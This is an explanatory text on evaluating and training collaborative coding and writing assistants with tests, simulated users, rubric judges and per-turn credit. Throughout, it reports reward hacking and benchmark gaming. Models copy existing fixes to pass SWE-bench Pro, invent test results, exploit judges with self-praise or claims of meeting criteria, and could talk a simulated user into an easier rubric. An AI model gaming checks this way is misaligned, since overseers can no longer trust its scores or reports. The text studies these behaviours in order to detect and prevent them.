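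Even a thorough test suite checks only what a program does when it runs. A maintainer may still reject a fix that passes every test because it copies the same code into four places or ignores the project's conventions.

### Passing the tests without solving the task

A model can pass by remembering or finding a solution instead of working one out. When OpenAI asked several leading models about SWE-bench Verified, all of them could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible from the description alone. On SWE-bench Pro, the best models passed 80.3 percent of tasks. If about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, the best model passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the set. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses, memory or outside help must explain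 the rest.

Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, reports an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the existing repair in 63 percent of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved. When Cursor blocked the sources the model had used, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. The score would have fallen much further if the model had needed to look up the repair in all of those tasks, so it could apparently solve most of them without doing so. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions.

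Developers respond mainly by limiting what the assistant can access and reading the records of its runs. *UserSWE* hides the tests, the gold patch and the original bug report from the assistant, prevents it from looking up later versions of the project, and logs its outside searches. After each batch of runs, a separate model checks the records for 13 known problems, including invented test results, and the researchers add new ones as they find them. The review takes about one working day per batch. A score becomes invalid only if the suspicious behaviour changed the result. These precautions matter even more in training, which makes any undetected shortcut that earns a reward more common.

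As in the mathematics exercises, the simulated user can give the answer away. It has to know something about the test results to complain about the right thing, so it could reveal a test's name or its expected output. In *UserSWE*, one model proposes the verdict and the user's next message, and a second model, the reviewer, may rewrite both before they take effect. The reviewer rewrote 40.9 percent of the proposals. User messages that broke the rules on what the user may say accounted for 14 percent of the objections GPT-5.6 Sol raised as reviewer and 42 percent of those Claude Opus 5 raised.

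### Users who change their minds, and choices that nobody tested

The author of a test decides before the conversation begins what the program should do. Suppose the shop owner first asks for dates in UTC, the international standard time, then sees the file and realizes the warehouse needs local time. The tests still check for UTC. An assistant that follows the new instruction scores 0 and one that ignores it scores 1, so training teaches the assistant to disregard late changes.

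*UserSWE* avoids the conflict by keeping the goal fixed. The simulated user may be vague or mistaken about the cause, and a second bug may appear after the first, but the correct behaviour stays the same. This makes scores comparable, but the assistant gets no practice with users who change their minds. *Terminal-Universe* lets its simulated user replace an earlier requirement. The user must then identify the requirement that no longer applies, so that the next round's tests can follow the new one. However, a model writes these tests during the conversation, and there is no maintainer's repair to compare them with.

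Users also care about things that no test covers, such as how the code is organized, whether it needs a new library and how large the change is. In *UserSWE*, the typical repair changed 184 lines for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 1,146 lines for GLM-5.3 on the same set of tasks. Both repairs pass if the tests succeed, although the longer one takes more work to read and maintain.

A test for each of these choices would only replace the user's preference with the test author's. For the choices that matter most, a designer can instead write several versions of the exercise, each with its own tests. In half of them, for example, the user wants the export to skip an order with an invalid date, and in the other half to stop with an error. The user states the preference if the assistant asks. An assistant that always picks the same behaviour fails half the time.

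### Auditing a test suite before training with it

1. Run the suite several times on the unrepaired program and on the reference solution. All the tests for new behaviour should fail on the unrepaired program, and all tests should pass on the reference. Remove any test whose result varies between runs.
2. Match every check to a sentence in the hidden goal. If there isn't one, delete the check or add the requirement to what the simulated user knows.
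3. Ask people or models who haven't seen the reference to write several correct solutions, and loosen any test that rejects one of them.
4. Write faulty solutions on purpose: one that changes nothing, one that handles only the examples in the request, and one for each hidden requirement that ignores it. Add tests until the suite rejects them all.
5. List the decisions that belong to the user and make the tests follow the user's choice. If the user can change a requirement during the conversation, drop the old tests from that turn on.
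6. Keep the tests, the reference solution and later versions of the project away from the assistant, and search the simulated user's messages for test names and expected outputs.
7. Run a capable assistant on a sample of the exercises and have engineers read both the failures and the passes. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified began from failures, which is a good way to find strict tests and a poor way to find lenient ones. Repeat this step during training, since the assistant may learn to exploit weaknesses that it did not use at the start.

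## Scoring documents and designs with automatic graders

Suppose a library asks an assistant to write a notice about its new opening hours. Hundreds of different notices would be acceptable, and no program can test them as it would test code. Developers grade such work either by measuring how many words it shares with a reference text or by having a language model grade it against written criteria.

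### Overlap with a reference text

MediumDocEdit-Chat is the document task in *COLLABLLM*. Wu and colleagues took 100 articles from the publishing site Medium as hidden targets and summarized each into a writing problem for the simulated user. At the end of the conversation, they extract the assistant's document and compute its BLEU score against the original article.

BLEU, a metric from machine translation research, computes the share of a text's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in a reference text, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. A text shorter than the reference loses points. On a scale of 0 to 100, the untrained assistant scored 32.2, the same assistant instructed to ask questions scored 35.0, and the best trained version scored 38.5.

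Zeng and colleagues use the same collection of articles but a different measure, ROUGE-L. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. If that series has $L$ words, the assistant's text $m$ words and the reference $n$ words, the score is

$$F_1=\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Suppose the reference notice is "The library opens at nine on Saturdays". A grader finds the longest sequence of words that a draft shares with it in the same order, doubles its length, and divides by the total number of words in both texts. The draft "The library opens at noon on Saturdays" shares six words in order, so it scores 12/14, or 0.86. For the draft "On Saturdays you can visit from nine", the longest shared sequence is "on Saturdays", so it scores 4/14, or 0.29. The first draft scores higher even though its opening time is three hours late and the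 second draft is correct. BLEU also ranks the first draft higher, giving it 0.49 and the second 0, because the second shares no run of three words with the reference.

A single wrong word matters less in a full article, but the measure still rewards matching the original writer's wording, examples and order of points. A better article with a different structure therefore scores badly, and the assistant cannot get the exact sentences by questioning a user who has only a general idea of the piece. Even the fully trained assistant of Zeng and colleagues scored only 19.08 out of 100.

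The results also suggest that most of the gain had little to do with the user. With plain GRPO, every conversation ended with the first draft, so training made no use of the user's replies. The score still rose from 13.69 to 17.92, about four fifths of the total improvement. The visible text grew from 259 to 353 tokens, and the assistant probably also learned how a typical Medium article reads. The full method, with nearly five visible replies per conversation, added another 1.2 points.

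Overlap is as repeatable as a test suite and takes almost no compute. It suits tasks where the user wants something close to a known text, such as a standard letter. For freer tasks, a designer should at least have a second person write from the same brief and score the result. If a competent human version scores 25, a score of 19 is much better than it looks.

### Turning written criteria into a number

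The alternative is a language-model judge with a *rubric*, which either describes what each grade means or lists criteria to check one at a time. Imai and colleagues describe grades from 1 to 5. A travel plan gets a 3 if it covers every day but leaves some meals blank or has impossible timings. It gets a 5 if it names the flights, the hotels and a restaurant for each meal, and fits the traveller's budget and interests. The judge justifies the grade in two to four sentences before giving it.

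A five-point scale is coarse for training. Four drafts that all get a 4 give GRPO nothing to compare. A list of criteria makes finer distinctions, and Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula for turning one into a reward:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. The reward lies between 0 and 1.

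For the library notice, a designer might give 5 points for stating the new hours, 3 for the date they begin, 2 for a telephone number and −4 for an invented claim. A notice that omits the date but is otherwise sound earns 11/14, or 0.79. One that includes everything but also announces a café that doesn't exist earns 10/14, or 0.71. The library might consider the café a far worse fault than the small difference in scores suggests. A blank page earns 4/14, or 0.29, because it contains no invented claim. As with the program that earned half marks for an unfixed bug, the designer can prevent this last result by giving zero to any notice that omits the hours.

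Lists of criteria also stop distinguishing between drafts once the assistant has learned to satisfy them. *OPD Before RL* (2026), a study of training against rubrics, reports that after 600 steps of one run, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2 percent of prompts. On those prompts, only other parts of the reward, such as a length penalty, could still separate the answers.

### What the judge receives

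The judge in Imai and colleagues' study receives the original request and the finished artifact, along with parts of the code history for data analysis tasks. It has no access to the rest of the conversation or to a hidden goal. If a traveller mentions a budget only in their third message, the judge may give full marks to a plan that ignores it, even though the rubric includes respecting the budget, because the budget isn't in the judge's input. Imai and colleagues use the grades to compare finished sessions, but in training, a judge like this would give the assistant little reason to ask about anything the opening request left out.

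*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read real conversations between people and chatbots and summarize what each person wanted. In training, the simulated user and the judges receive this summary, but the assistant has to work out what the user wants. The judges also receive the whole conversation, so they can mark down an assistant that never found this out. However, a short summary such as "rewrite a text concisely" leaves out most of what makes a particular document right.

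A judge that grades the whole conversation also reads everything the assistant wrote about its own work, and a pleasant exchange can make up for a weak document. If the score is supposed to measure the document, the judge should receive only the final version and the full hidden goal. A separate score can measure how engaging the conversation was, as in *COLLABLLM*.

### Charts and web pages

Imai and colleagues also collected 42 sessions in which university students used GPT-5.1 to analyse a set of real chatbot conversations. Each student chose a hypothesis, tested it in Python and submitted a chart with a short interpretation. The judge receives the instructions, the final code and the output. A basic or unclear chart, or a weak statistical test, limits the score to 3. A 5 requires a polished and well-labelled chart, a suitable test, clean code and a conclusion with caveats.

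A single grade for a document or design doesn't show which parts are good. An attractive chart of the wrong calculation and a clumsy chart of the right one could both get a 3. If a developer trains on that grade, the assistant may improve whichever part is easiest. Separate scores for the calculation and the presentation would show which one improved.

The form in which the judge sees a design also matters. It is hard to tell from a web page's code whether the text overlaps the pictures on a phone. A screenshot shows this clearly, but not whether the buttons work. It makes sense for ordinary software to check everything it can. It can load the page at several screen widths, follow every link, compare the values in a chart with the source table, and measure the contrast between text and background, for which the international accessibility guidelines set a minimum of 4.5 to 1 for ordinary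 text. The judge then only has to grade what remains, such as whether the most prominent thing on the page is what the user wanted visitors to notice.

### How closely judges agree with people

To check their judge, Imai and colleagues had two of the researchers grade 60 sessions of travel planning, data analysis and literature review, and all 42 chart sessions, using the same rubrics as the judge. The judge's rank correlation with the human grades was .68 for the first group and .74 for the charts, where 1 means that two graders ranked the work in the same order and 0 means that their rankings were unrelated. The two humans' correlation with each other was .81, so the judge matched human grades somewhat less closely than a second person did.

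These figures are respectable, but they are weaker evidence about training than they seem. The human graders applied the researchers' own rubrics, so the figures don't show that the rubrics measure what users care about. The researchers also chose the 60 sessions to cover the full range of grades, and a mixture of terrible and excellent work is easier to rank than the decent drafts that training soon produces. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result of training depends on how accurate the reward is among the best responses, which an overall correlation may not reveal.

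A rank correlation also doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by comparing several possible judges' verdicts on each criterion with the majority verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On science questions, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel on 24.2 percent of the criteria, giving undeserved credit on 19.8 percent and wrongly refusing credit on 4.4 percent. In medicine, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave undeserved credit on 37.1 percent of the criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model, agreed with the panel on about 92 percent in both subjects. The panel is imperfect, but its members matched human graders about as well as human graders usually match each other.

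In training, it is more dangerous for a judge to accept a bad draft than to reject a good one, because the assistant learns to write more drafts like the bad one. Rejecting a good draft loses the assistant some useful practice.

### Training for a long time against one judge

Judges tend to favour long answers, flattery, certain words and formats, and answers that declare themselves correct. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as

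$$J=r_{\text{true}}+B+\epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the work, $B$ is the sum of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ is random error. *Reward hacking* happens when training raises $B$ while $r_{\text{true}}$ stalls or falls.

GRPO can quickly reinforce a judge's mistake. Suppose four drafts deserve 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and the judge adds 0.5 to the last because its text includes a claim that it is excellent. That draft's relative score is about +1.5, and the two best drafts get about −0.3. The next round of training makes such claims more likely and the better writing less likely.

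In normal training nobody knows $r_{\text{true}}$, so Wang and colleagues planted the bias themselves. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a judge that added 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. They also tracked the score without this bonus. They tested each feature on instruction-following tasks and on health questions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned the bias, and the rewarded score kept climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell. In the other two runs, the feature may have been too rare in the model's answers for it to learn the bias.

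The damage could exceed the model's gains from training. On HealthBench, a test of health answers, the untrained model scored 42.8, the model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4, and the one trained with a bias for self-praise scored 36.1. On WritingBench, a general writing test, the same three models scored 4.5, 4.1 and 3.3, so even training without the planted bias did some harm outside its subject. The misbehaviour began anywhere between steps 68 and 478, so a short pilot run can miss it. It began earlier when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers, because training reinforced the two together.

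Real judges produce the same pattern without any planting. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent over the run with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with GPT-OSS-120B. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other model was still improving at the end.

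The undeserved credits fell into three groups of similar size. For the library notice, if a criterion asks for the hours and the start date, the judge may accept the hours alone. It may also credit a start date that a reader could guess but the notice never states, or accept a paragraph about opening hours in general when the criterion asks for Saturday's. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, with almost the same proportions in each group. Splitting compound criteria into single facts before training begins should prevent some of these mistakes.

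A more accurate judge can't repair a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when given a rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers without one, even when the training used GPT-OSS-120B. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Every criterion in these rubrics had a positive weight, so an answer could gain points by including more and lost none for padding. Criteria that subtract points would help, though *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that someone has to write them.

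### Countermeasures and their limits

The simplest countermeasure is to use several judges. Suh and colleagues average the scores of two, Qwen3-32B and a Mistral model, so an assistant gains less from exploiting a weakness that only one of them has. Averaging doesn't help when both have the same weakness, and a bias toward long answers is common enough that they may well share it.

Suh and colleagues then have three other judges, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, vote on the trained assistant. New judges can reveal that the assistant has adapted to the training judges, but their results need careful interpretation. In one run, the training judges' score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, while the new judges preferred the trained assistant to the original in only 55.4 percent of comparisons, and real users preferred it about half the time. The training judges were not the main problem, because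 the new judges' preference rose to 68.4 percent when the training judges stayed the same and the simulated user was more realistic. Test judges can also favor the same features as the training judges. In Wang and colleagues' study, some of the models that had learned to exploit a bias scored as well as before on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, perhaps for this reason.

Other methods change the rubric or how the judge applies it. *OPD Before RL* found answers that earned marks by claiming to meet the criteria. Its revised instructions tell the judge to ignore such claims and to quote the text that satisfies each criterion about content. Regrading answers from training lowered their average score from 0.83 to 0.42. *Rubric Dropout* uses a random part of the rubric at each step, so the criteria keep changing without extra calls to the judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) notes that such measures leave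 the rubric's faults in place, and instead repairs the rubric before training. *CARE* (2026) updates the criteria during training to catch tricks nobody anticipated at the start.

Stopping training in time also limits the damage. Mahmoud and colleagues describe a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. The difference between the two likelihoods shrinks as the model learns the rubric. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end. The method can show that the model has stopped learning the rubric, but not that the rubric is wrong.

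For that, people have to read the work. A developer can regularly take a random sample, have people grade it without seeing the judge's score or knowing which version of the assistant produced it, and stop training when the judge's average rises but theirs doesn't. *CARE* describes fresh human feedback as the standard remedy, but costly and slow. Small samples also miss small changes. If human grades on a five-point scale typically vary by about one point, the average of 50 documents is uncertain by about 0.14, so a fall of less than 0.4 between two checks could easily be chance. Graders should therefore write down what irritates them. Complaints about padding from fifty readers are useful well before the average grade moves.

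### Whose taste the grader applies

Overlap scoring measures a document against the taste of whoever wrote the reference article. Rubric scoring measures it against the taste of the rubric's author or, wherever the rubric is vague, of the model that applies it. In training, the simulated user can be given the same standard as the grader, so the two never conflict, but a real user may want something else.

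Imai and colleagues' travel rubric gives its highest grade only to plans that name a restaurant for every meal. Someone who wants two free afternoons and no reservations would be better off with a plan that the judge marks down. Their data suggest that such mismatches between grades and users' preferences are common. Over 155 sessions, the correlation between the judge's grade and the user's own rating of the outcome was +0.14. For the chart task, the correlation between the judge's grade and the student's confidence in the result was zero.

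A traveller may be happy with a plan whose connecting flight leaves before the first one lands, an error that a careful judge would catch. But the judge can also be wrong, because the rubric marks down flight numbers that appear invented, and a judge that sees only the plan can't look them up.

People also disagree with each other, and with good reason. In Suh and colleagues' study, participants explained their choices between two assistants. One preferred the longer letter, "which is what i was aiming for", and another preferred the more direct text because a blog post should be short. One praised bold headings, and another objected to unnecessary titles. A rubric that rewards detail or headings in every document would serve half of these people badly, and an assistant trained on it would learn to stop asking users what they want.

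The best remedy is to limit the general rubric to what almost everyone wants, such as correct facts and a physically possible plan. Matters of taste can go into the hidden goal, like the shop's rule for invalid dates. For example, one simulated user wants a formal 80-word notice and another wants a friendly one with a picture, and each exercise has criteria to match. Sometimes the criterion should be that the assistant offered a choice and followed the user's answer, and the judge needs to see the conversation to check that.

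Some users change their minds after reading a draft, as the shop owner did about the time zone. If the simulated user is allowed to do the same, and a model writes the final rubric from the user's revised requirements, the assistant gains some influence over its own grading standard. If the assistant persuades the user that a short notice without a start date is enough, the rubric gets shorter too, and the assistant earns full marks for an easier task.

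## Passing the final score back to each turn

In *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an assistant and a simulated user have up to ten rounds to write a Python function. The assistant then gets a reward of 1 if the function passes ten hidden unit tests and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the assistant's first reply asks how the function should treat an empty file, its fourth ignores the user's answer, and its seventh repairs the mistake. If the function passes, the reward of 1 doesn't show which replies helped. *Credit assignment* is the task of working this out.

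Plain GRPO gives a useful question and a redundant one in the same conversation equal credit, as *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) points out. Over many conversations, useful questions still gain more credit than they lose, because they turn up more often in successful conversations than in failed ones. But this can take a lot of conversations. If asking about the empty file raises the chance of success from 40 to 60 percent, a developer needs about 50 conversations with the question and 50 without it before the difference clearly exceeds chance. If the question adds only 5 points, the developer needs about 800 of each.

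### Simulating what follows each reply

In *COLLABLLM*, Wu and colleagues score a reply by what happens after it. Starting just after the reply, the simulated user and the assistant continue the conversation several times. A scoring rule grades each version, and the average becomes the reply's score. For the assistant's reply $m_j$ at turn $j$, this is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j)=\mathbb{E}\big[R^*(t_{1:j}\cup t^f\mid g)\big]$$

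where $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including the reply, $t^f$ is one simulated continuation, $g$ is the hidden goal, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over continuations. The scoring rule $R^*$ has three terms:

$$R^*(t\mid g)\approx S(\mathrm{Extract}(t),y_g)-\min[\lambda\cdot\mathrm{TokenCount}(t),1]+R_{\mathrm{LLM}}(t)$$

The first term extracts the final program, answer or document from the conversation $t$ and compares it with the reference $y_g$, using unit tests for code. The second is a penalty, capped at 1, for the tokens that the user reads and writes. The third is a language-model judge's grade, from 0 to 1, for how engaging the assistant was.

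Success, length and engagement can therefore each change the score by up to one point. For coding and mathematics, $\lambda$ is 0.0005, so the length penalty reaches its maximum at 2,000 tokens. A failed conversation of 400 tokens with an engagement grade of 0.9 scores 0.7, which is higher than the 0.5 for a successful one of 2,000 tokens with a grade of 0.5.

The word-splitting request shows why the simulated continuations matter. The assistant can reply with a guessed program of 400 tokens, or with 100 tokens of questions about the splitter and the error handling. Suppose one of three continuations ends with a correct program after the guess, and two of three do after the questions. Suppose also that the conversations average 1,100 tokens after the guess and 660 after the questions. These figures and the grades in the table are invented, but they produce the same ranking that Wu and colleagues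 found.

| Reply and scoring | Success | Length charge | Engagement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, scored at once | 0 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Questions, scored at once | 0 | −0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Guess, average of three continuations | 0.33 | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Questions, average of three continuations | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

When the simulations continue to finished programs, the questions score clearly higher, but only about half of their lead comes from success. The rest comes from the shorter conversation and the higher engagement grade.

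The *look-ahead window* is the largest number of turns that a simulation may add. Running every simulation to its natural end would take a lot of computation, because the method needs several simulations for each reply it scores. Wu and colleagues tried windows of one, two and three turns on the document task. Longer windows generally gave better documents and more efficient conversations, but they chose two turns to limit the computation. With two turns and three simulations, scoring a single reply takes up to six messages from the simulated user and six from the assistant, plus the judge's work. A short window also misses benefits that appear later, so a question gets no credit if its answer becomes useful only after five turns.

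In a blog post about the project, Wu and colleagues stress that asking isn't always better than answering. Questions are essential in the game of 20 Questions, but in most situations repeated questions without progress waste time. The look-ahead accounts for this, since a pointless question lengthens the conversation without improving the result. The engagement grade partly counteracts this, because the judge's published instructions give the highest grade to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". Questions can therefore earn points even when the answers don't help.

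### What the look-ahead achieved

Wu and colleagues used these scores to train four versions of Llama-3.1-8B. To create the first training data, they had a stronger model, GPT-4o, write several replies at each turn, ranked the replies by score, and continued the conversation from the best one. One version learned to imitate the best replies. Another learned to prefer them to lower-ranked ones through direct preference optimization (DPO). The other two started from the first two and trained further while the simulations ran, one with DPO and one with PPO, the reinforcement-learning method from which GRPO derives.

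The fairest baseline is the untrained assistant instructed to ask questions, which had a pass rate of 11.0 percent on the coding task. Imitation raised this to 11.7 percent, DPO on the prepared data to 12.3, DPO with live simulations to 13.0 and PPO to 14.0.

The headline 18.5 percent improvement in task performance is a relative gain averaged over three tasks. The absolute gains were 1.8 points for documents, 2 points for coding and 4 points for mathematics. In mathematics, the best version solved 33 of the 200 problems and the prompted baseline solved 25. A gap that small could be due to chance, and the results include no margins of error.

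Engagement improved much more than success. On a scale of 0 to 100, the coding grade rose from 33.7 for the prompted baseline to 52.0 for the version with live DPO, and the document grade rose from 62 to 92. This is not surprising, because training rewarded engagement directly. The scores that trained all four versions included the engagement and length terms, so the gains in task performance can't be credited to the success check alone.

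An *ablation*, a comparison that removes or changes one part of a method at a time, could separate these effects. Wu and colleagues report one for the document task only, and the appendix adds no others. It compares the look-ahead with three rules that score a reply immediately: a judge's opinion of its helpfulness, the success check alone, and the full three-part rule. The look-ahead did better on document quality, length and engagement. This is reasonable evidence that simulating later turns helps, but no version combines the look-ahead with the success check alone. The only version trained purely on success scored each reply immediately, so a clarifying question received no reward.

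The extra terms probably matter most when the assistant is weak. Suppose each simulated continuation has a one-in-ten chance of producing a correct program, roughly the untrained assistant's pass rate. Comparing two replies takes six continuations, and all six fail about half the time. When they do, length and engagement decide which reply the assistant learns to prefer.

GPT-4o wrote the replies in the prepared conversations, so some of the improvement may come from imitating a stronger model rather than from how the researchers ranked its replies. Training on the same replies ranked at random would have tested this.

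### Predicting the user's next reply

Zeng and colleagues keep one shared score for the whole conversation and add a second training signal, which comes from the user's replies. The assistant works in a loop:

1. It writes a short plan and chooses to ask a question, write a draft, or submit the last draft that the user saw.
2. If it chooses to draft, it writes a version that the user doesn't see yet. It then predicts, in the user's voice, how the user would reply to it.
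3. A fixed set of rules labels the predicted reply as satisfied or unsatisfied. A question mark, or a word such as "wrong", "still" or "add", counts as unsatisfied.
4. If the label is unsatisfied, the assistant revises the draft in light of the predicted complaint, up to three times. The user then sees the latest draft and replies.

In the paper's example, a user wants a piece of writing that includes a section on Ultron. The assistant asks about the tone and writes a draft, then predicts that the user will find the Ultron section weak. It strengthens the section before showing the user anything, and the user accepts the first version they see.

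The assistant learns to predict the simulated user's replies by comparing its guesses with the replies themselves. The user replies only to the draft it sees, so after the conversation ends, Zeng and colleagues ask the simulated user how it would have replied to each discarded draft. Training raises the probability the assistant assigns to these replies. GRPO supplies one number per conversation, while the prediction signal supplies a target for every word of every reply and could easily overwhelm it. The researchers therefore limit the prediction signal to half the strength of GRPO's update.

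In this method, all turns share the final score, and the assistant also gets a separate lesson at each draft about what the user would object to. The table shows the effect on task scores. The figure after ± is the standard error, which indicates how much a score could vary by chance.

| Training method | Mathematics | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO, without the loop | 74.1 ± 1.7 | 48.9 ± 3.2 | 17.9 ± 0.3 |
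| Loop, success check only | 77.2 ± 1.8 | 48.1 ± 3.2 | 18.1 ± 0.4 |
| Loop, success check and small effort penalty | 77.8 ± 1.8 | 47.0 ± 3.1 | 18.0 ± 0.4 |
| Loop and prediction training, success check only | 82.2 ± 1.6 | 54.4 ± 3.2 | 19.2 ± 0.4 |
| Full method: loop, prediction training and effort penalty | 79.6 ± 1.7 | 51.1 ± 3.1 | 19.1 ± 0.5 |

The full method beats plain GRPO by 5.5 points in mathematics and 2.1 points in coding. The coding gap is smaller than one standard error, so it is weak evidence on its own. Plain GRPO also used simpler instructions without the loop, so the prediction signal is not the only difference between the two methods. The loop alone accounts for about 3 of the 5.5 points in mathematics and adds nothing in coding.

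The better test compares versions that all use the loop. Adding prediction training raised the score in all three subjects, both with and without the effort penalty. In coding, the gains were 4.1 and 6.3 points. The six improvements together are more convincing than any one alone, but the standard errors don't cover differences between training runs, and the published settings list only one random seed.

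The assistant also became better at predicting replies. Zeng and colleagues measured the word overlap between predicted and actual replies on a scale of 0 to 100. In coding, it rose from 14.0 to 43.8, but ended at 12.8 without prediction training. The rise in mathematics, from 11.9 to 19.7, is smaller than it looks because the untrained assistant often made no prediction. The better predictions were accompanied by better repairs when the first program failed some tests. In those cases, the full method's average score reached 46.2 by the end of the conversation, against 40.5 for the same loop without prediction training.

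All these results come from the simulated user that also supplied the training replies, and its objections may be much more predictable than a real person's. Predicting objections also can't replace information that only the user has. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that revising on a guess about that information would make the assistant overconfident, and that it should ask instead. In their coding task, however, it had almost stopped asking by the end of training.

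*MIMESIS* (2026) describes a related method that gives feedback on individual replies. It combines whole-conversation GRPO with coaching notes drawn from the simulated user's private thoughts and reactions. The notes guide the assistant only in training, and it still writes its replies from the visible conversation.

### Giving each turn its own score

The methods so far either simulate future turns or leave the final score undivided. A developer can also try to calculate directly how much credit each turn deserves. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested several simple rules for doing this on interactive exercises such as planning a trip and solving a riddle. Most of these exercises give a small reward whenever a turn makes measurable progress.

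Take a game in which the assistant must guess what the user is thinking of. It asks an irrelevant question, then one that rules out half the possibilities, then guesses wrongly, then guesses correctly. Only the last turn earns a reward. One rule passes part of that reward back to earlier turns:

$$\tilde r_t=\sum_{j=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-t}r_j$$

Here $r_j$ is the reward at turn $j$, $T$ is the last turn, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1. Another rule squeezes every reward into the range from 0.5 to 1, so that a turn without a reward still gets some credit. With a discount of 0.8, the rules give these scores:

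| Turn | Raw reward | Discounted future reward | Rescaled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant question | 0 | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| Useful question | 0 | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| Wrong guess | 0 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Right guess | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

None of the rules singles out the useful question. The raw rewards give it no credit, and the rescaled ones give it the same credit as the irrelevant question. The discounted rule gives it less credit than the wrong guess, because the guess came later. Qian and colleagues report that training on the raw rewards soon collapsed, and describe the other rules as sometimes misleading.

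Giving every turn the same score worked best on average. Across all eight exercises, an assistant with 8 billion parameters scored 0.565 with equal turn scores, 0.554 with discounted future rewards and 0.534 with rescaled ones. A 4-billion-parameter assistant also did best with equal scores. How the whole conversation was scored made a bigger difference. The larger assistant scored 0.565 when earlier progress counted for more than later progress, and 0.508 when the rewards were simply added up. This comparison supports the kind of discount for late success that *UserSWE* uses. Better turn scores might still help, since the rules tested were crude.

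### Learning turn scores from the results

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, train a second model to estimate the value of each turn from the final scores alone. It starts as a copy of the assistant. Its score for the assistant's reply at turn $k$ depends on how much more likely it is to write that reply than a fixed reference model is:

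$$s_k=\beta\sum_{i}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_{k,i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{k,i})}$$

Here $y_{k,i}$ is the $i$-th token of the reply, $\pi_\phi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the second model and the reference model give it, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. Training adjusts the second model until the sum of the turn scores predicts whether the conversation succeeded. Replies typical of successful conversations therefore get high scores.

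The more stable version of the method uses these scores to divide the final reward $R$ among the turns:

$$r_k=R\cdot\frac{e^{s_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\eta}}$$

If a successful conversation has three replies with scores of 2, 0.5 and 0, and $\eta$ is 1, they receive 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10 of the reward. A larger $\eta$ makes the shares more equal, and a small one gives nearly all the reward to the top-scoring reply. GRPO then compares each reply's share with the shares at the same turn in the other conversations of the group.

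Wang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics tutoring, document writing and medical consultations, using a small assistant (Qwen2.5-3B). Compared with GRPO using one shared score, the divided reward raised accuracy in mathematics from 26.4 to 31.1 percent, the overlap score for documents from 39.3 to 42.8, and the diagnosis score in medicine from 66.4 to 71.7. Dividing the reward at random gave 26.6, 38.5 and 62.0, so the gains probably came from the learned shares rather than from division alone. When a language-model judge set the shares instead, the gains in mathematics and documents were nearly as large, but the result in medicine was worse than with the shared score.

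The learned scores also agreed fairly well with human opinion. Three experts chose the best and the worst reply in each of 32 conversations, and the method matched 48 of their 64 choices. Random ranking would match about 16, while Gemini 3.0 Pro matched 58. The method disagreed with the experts on one choice in four, and training on its scores also teaches the assistant those mistakes.

Some of the errors follow from the formula. If the final score is 0, every turn receives 0, whatever its share. With pass-or-fail scoring, the method therefore separates good turns from bad ones only in conversations that succeeded.

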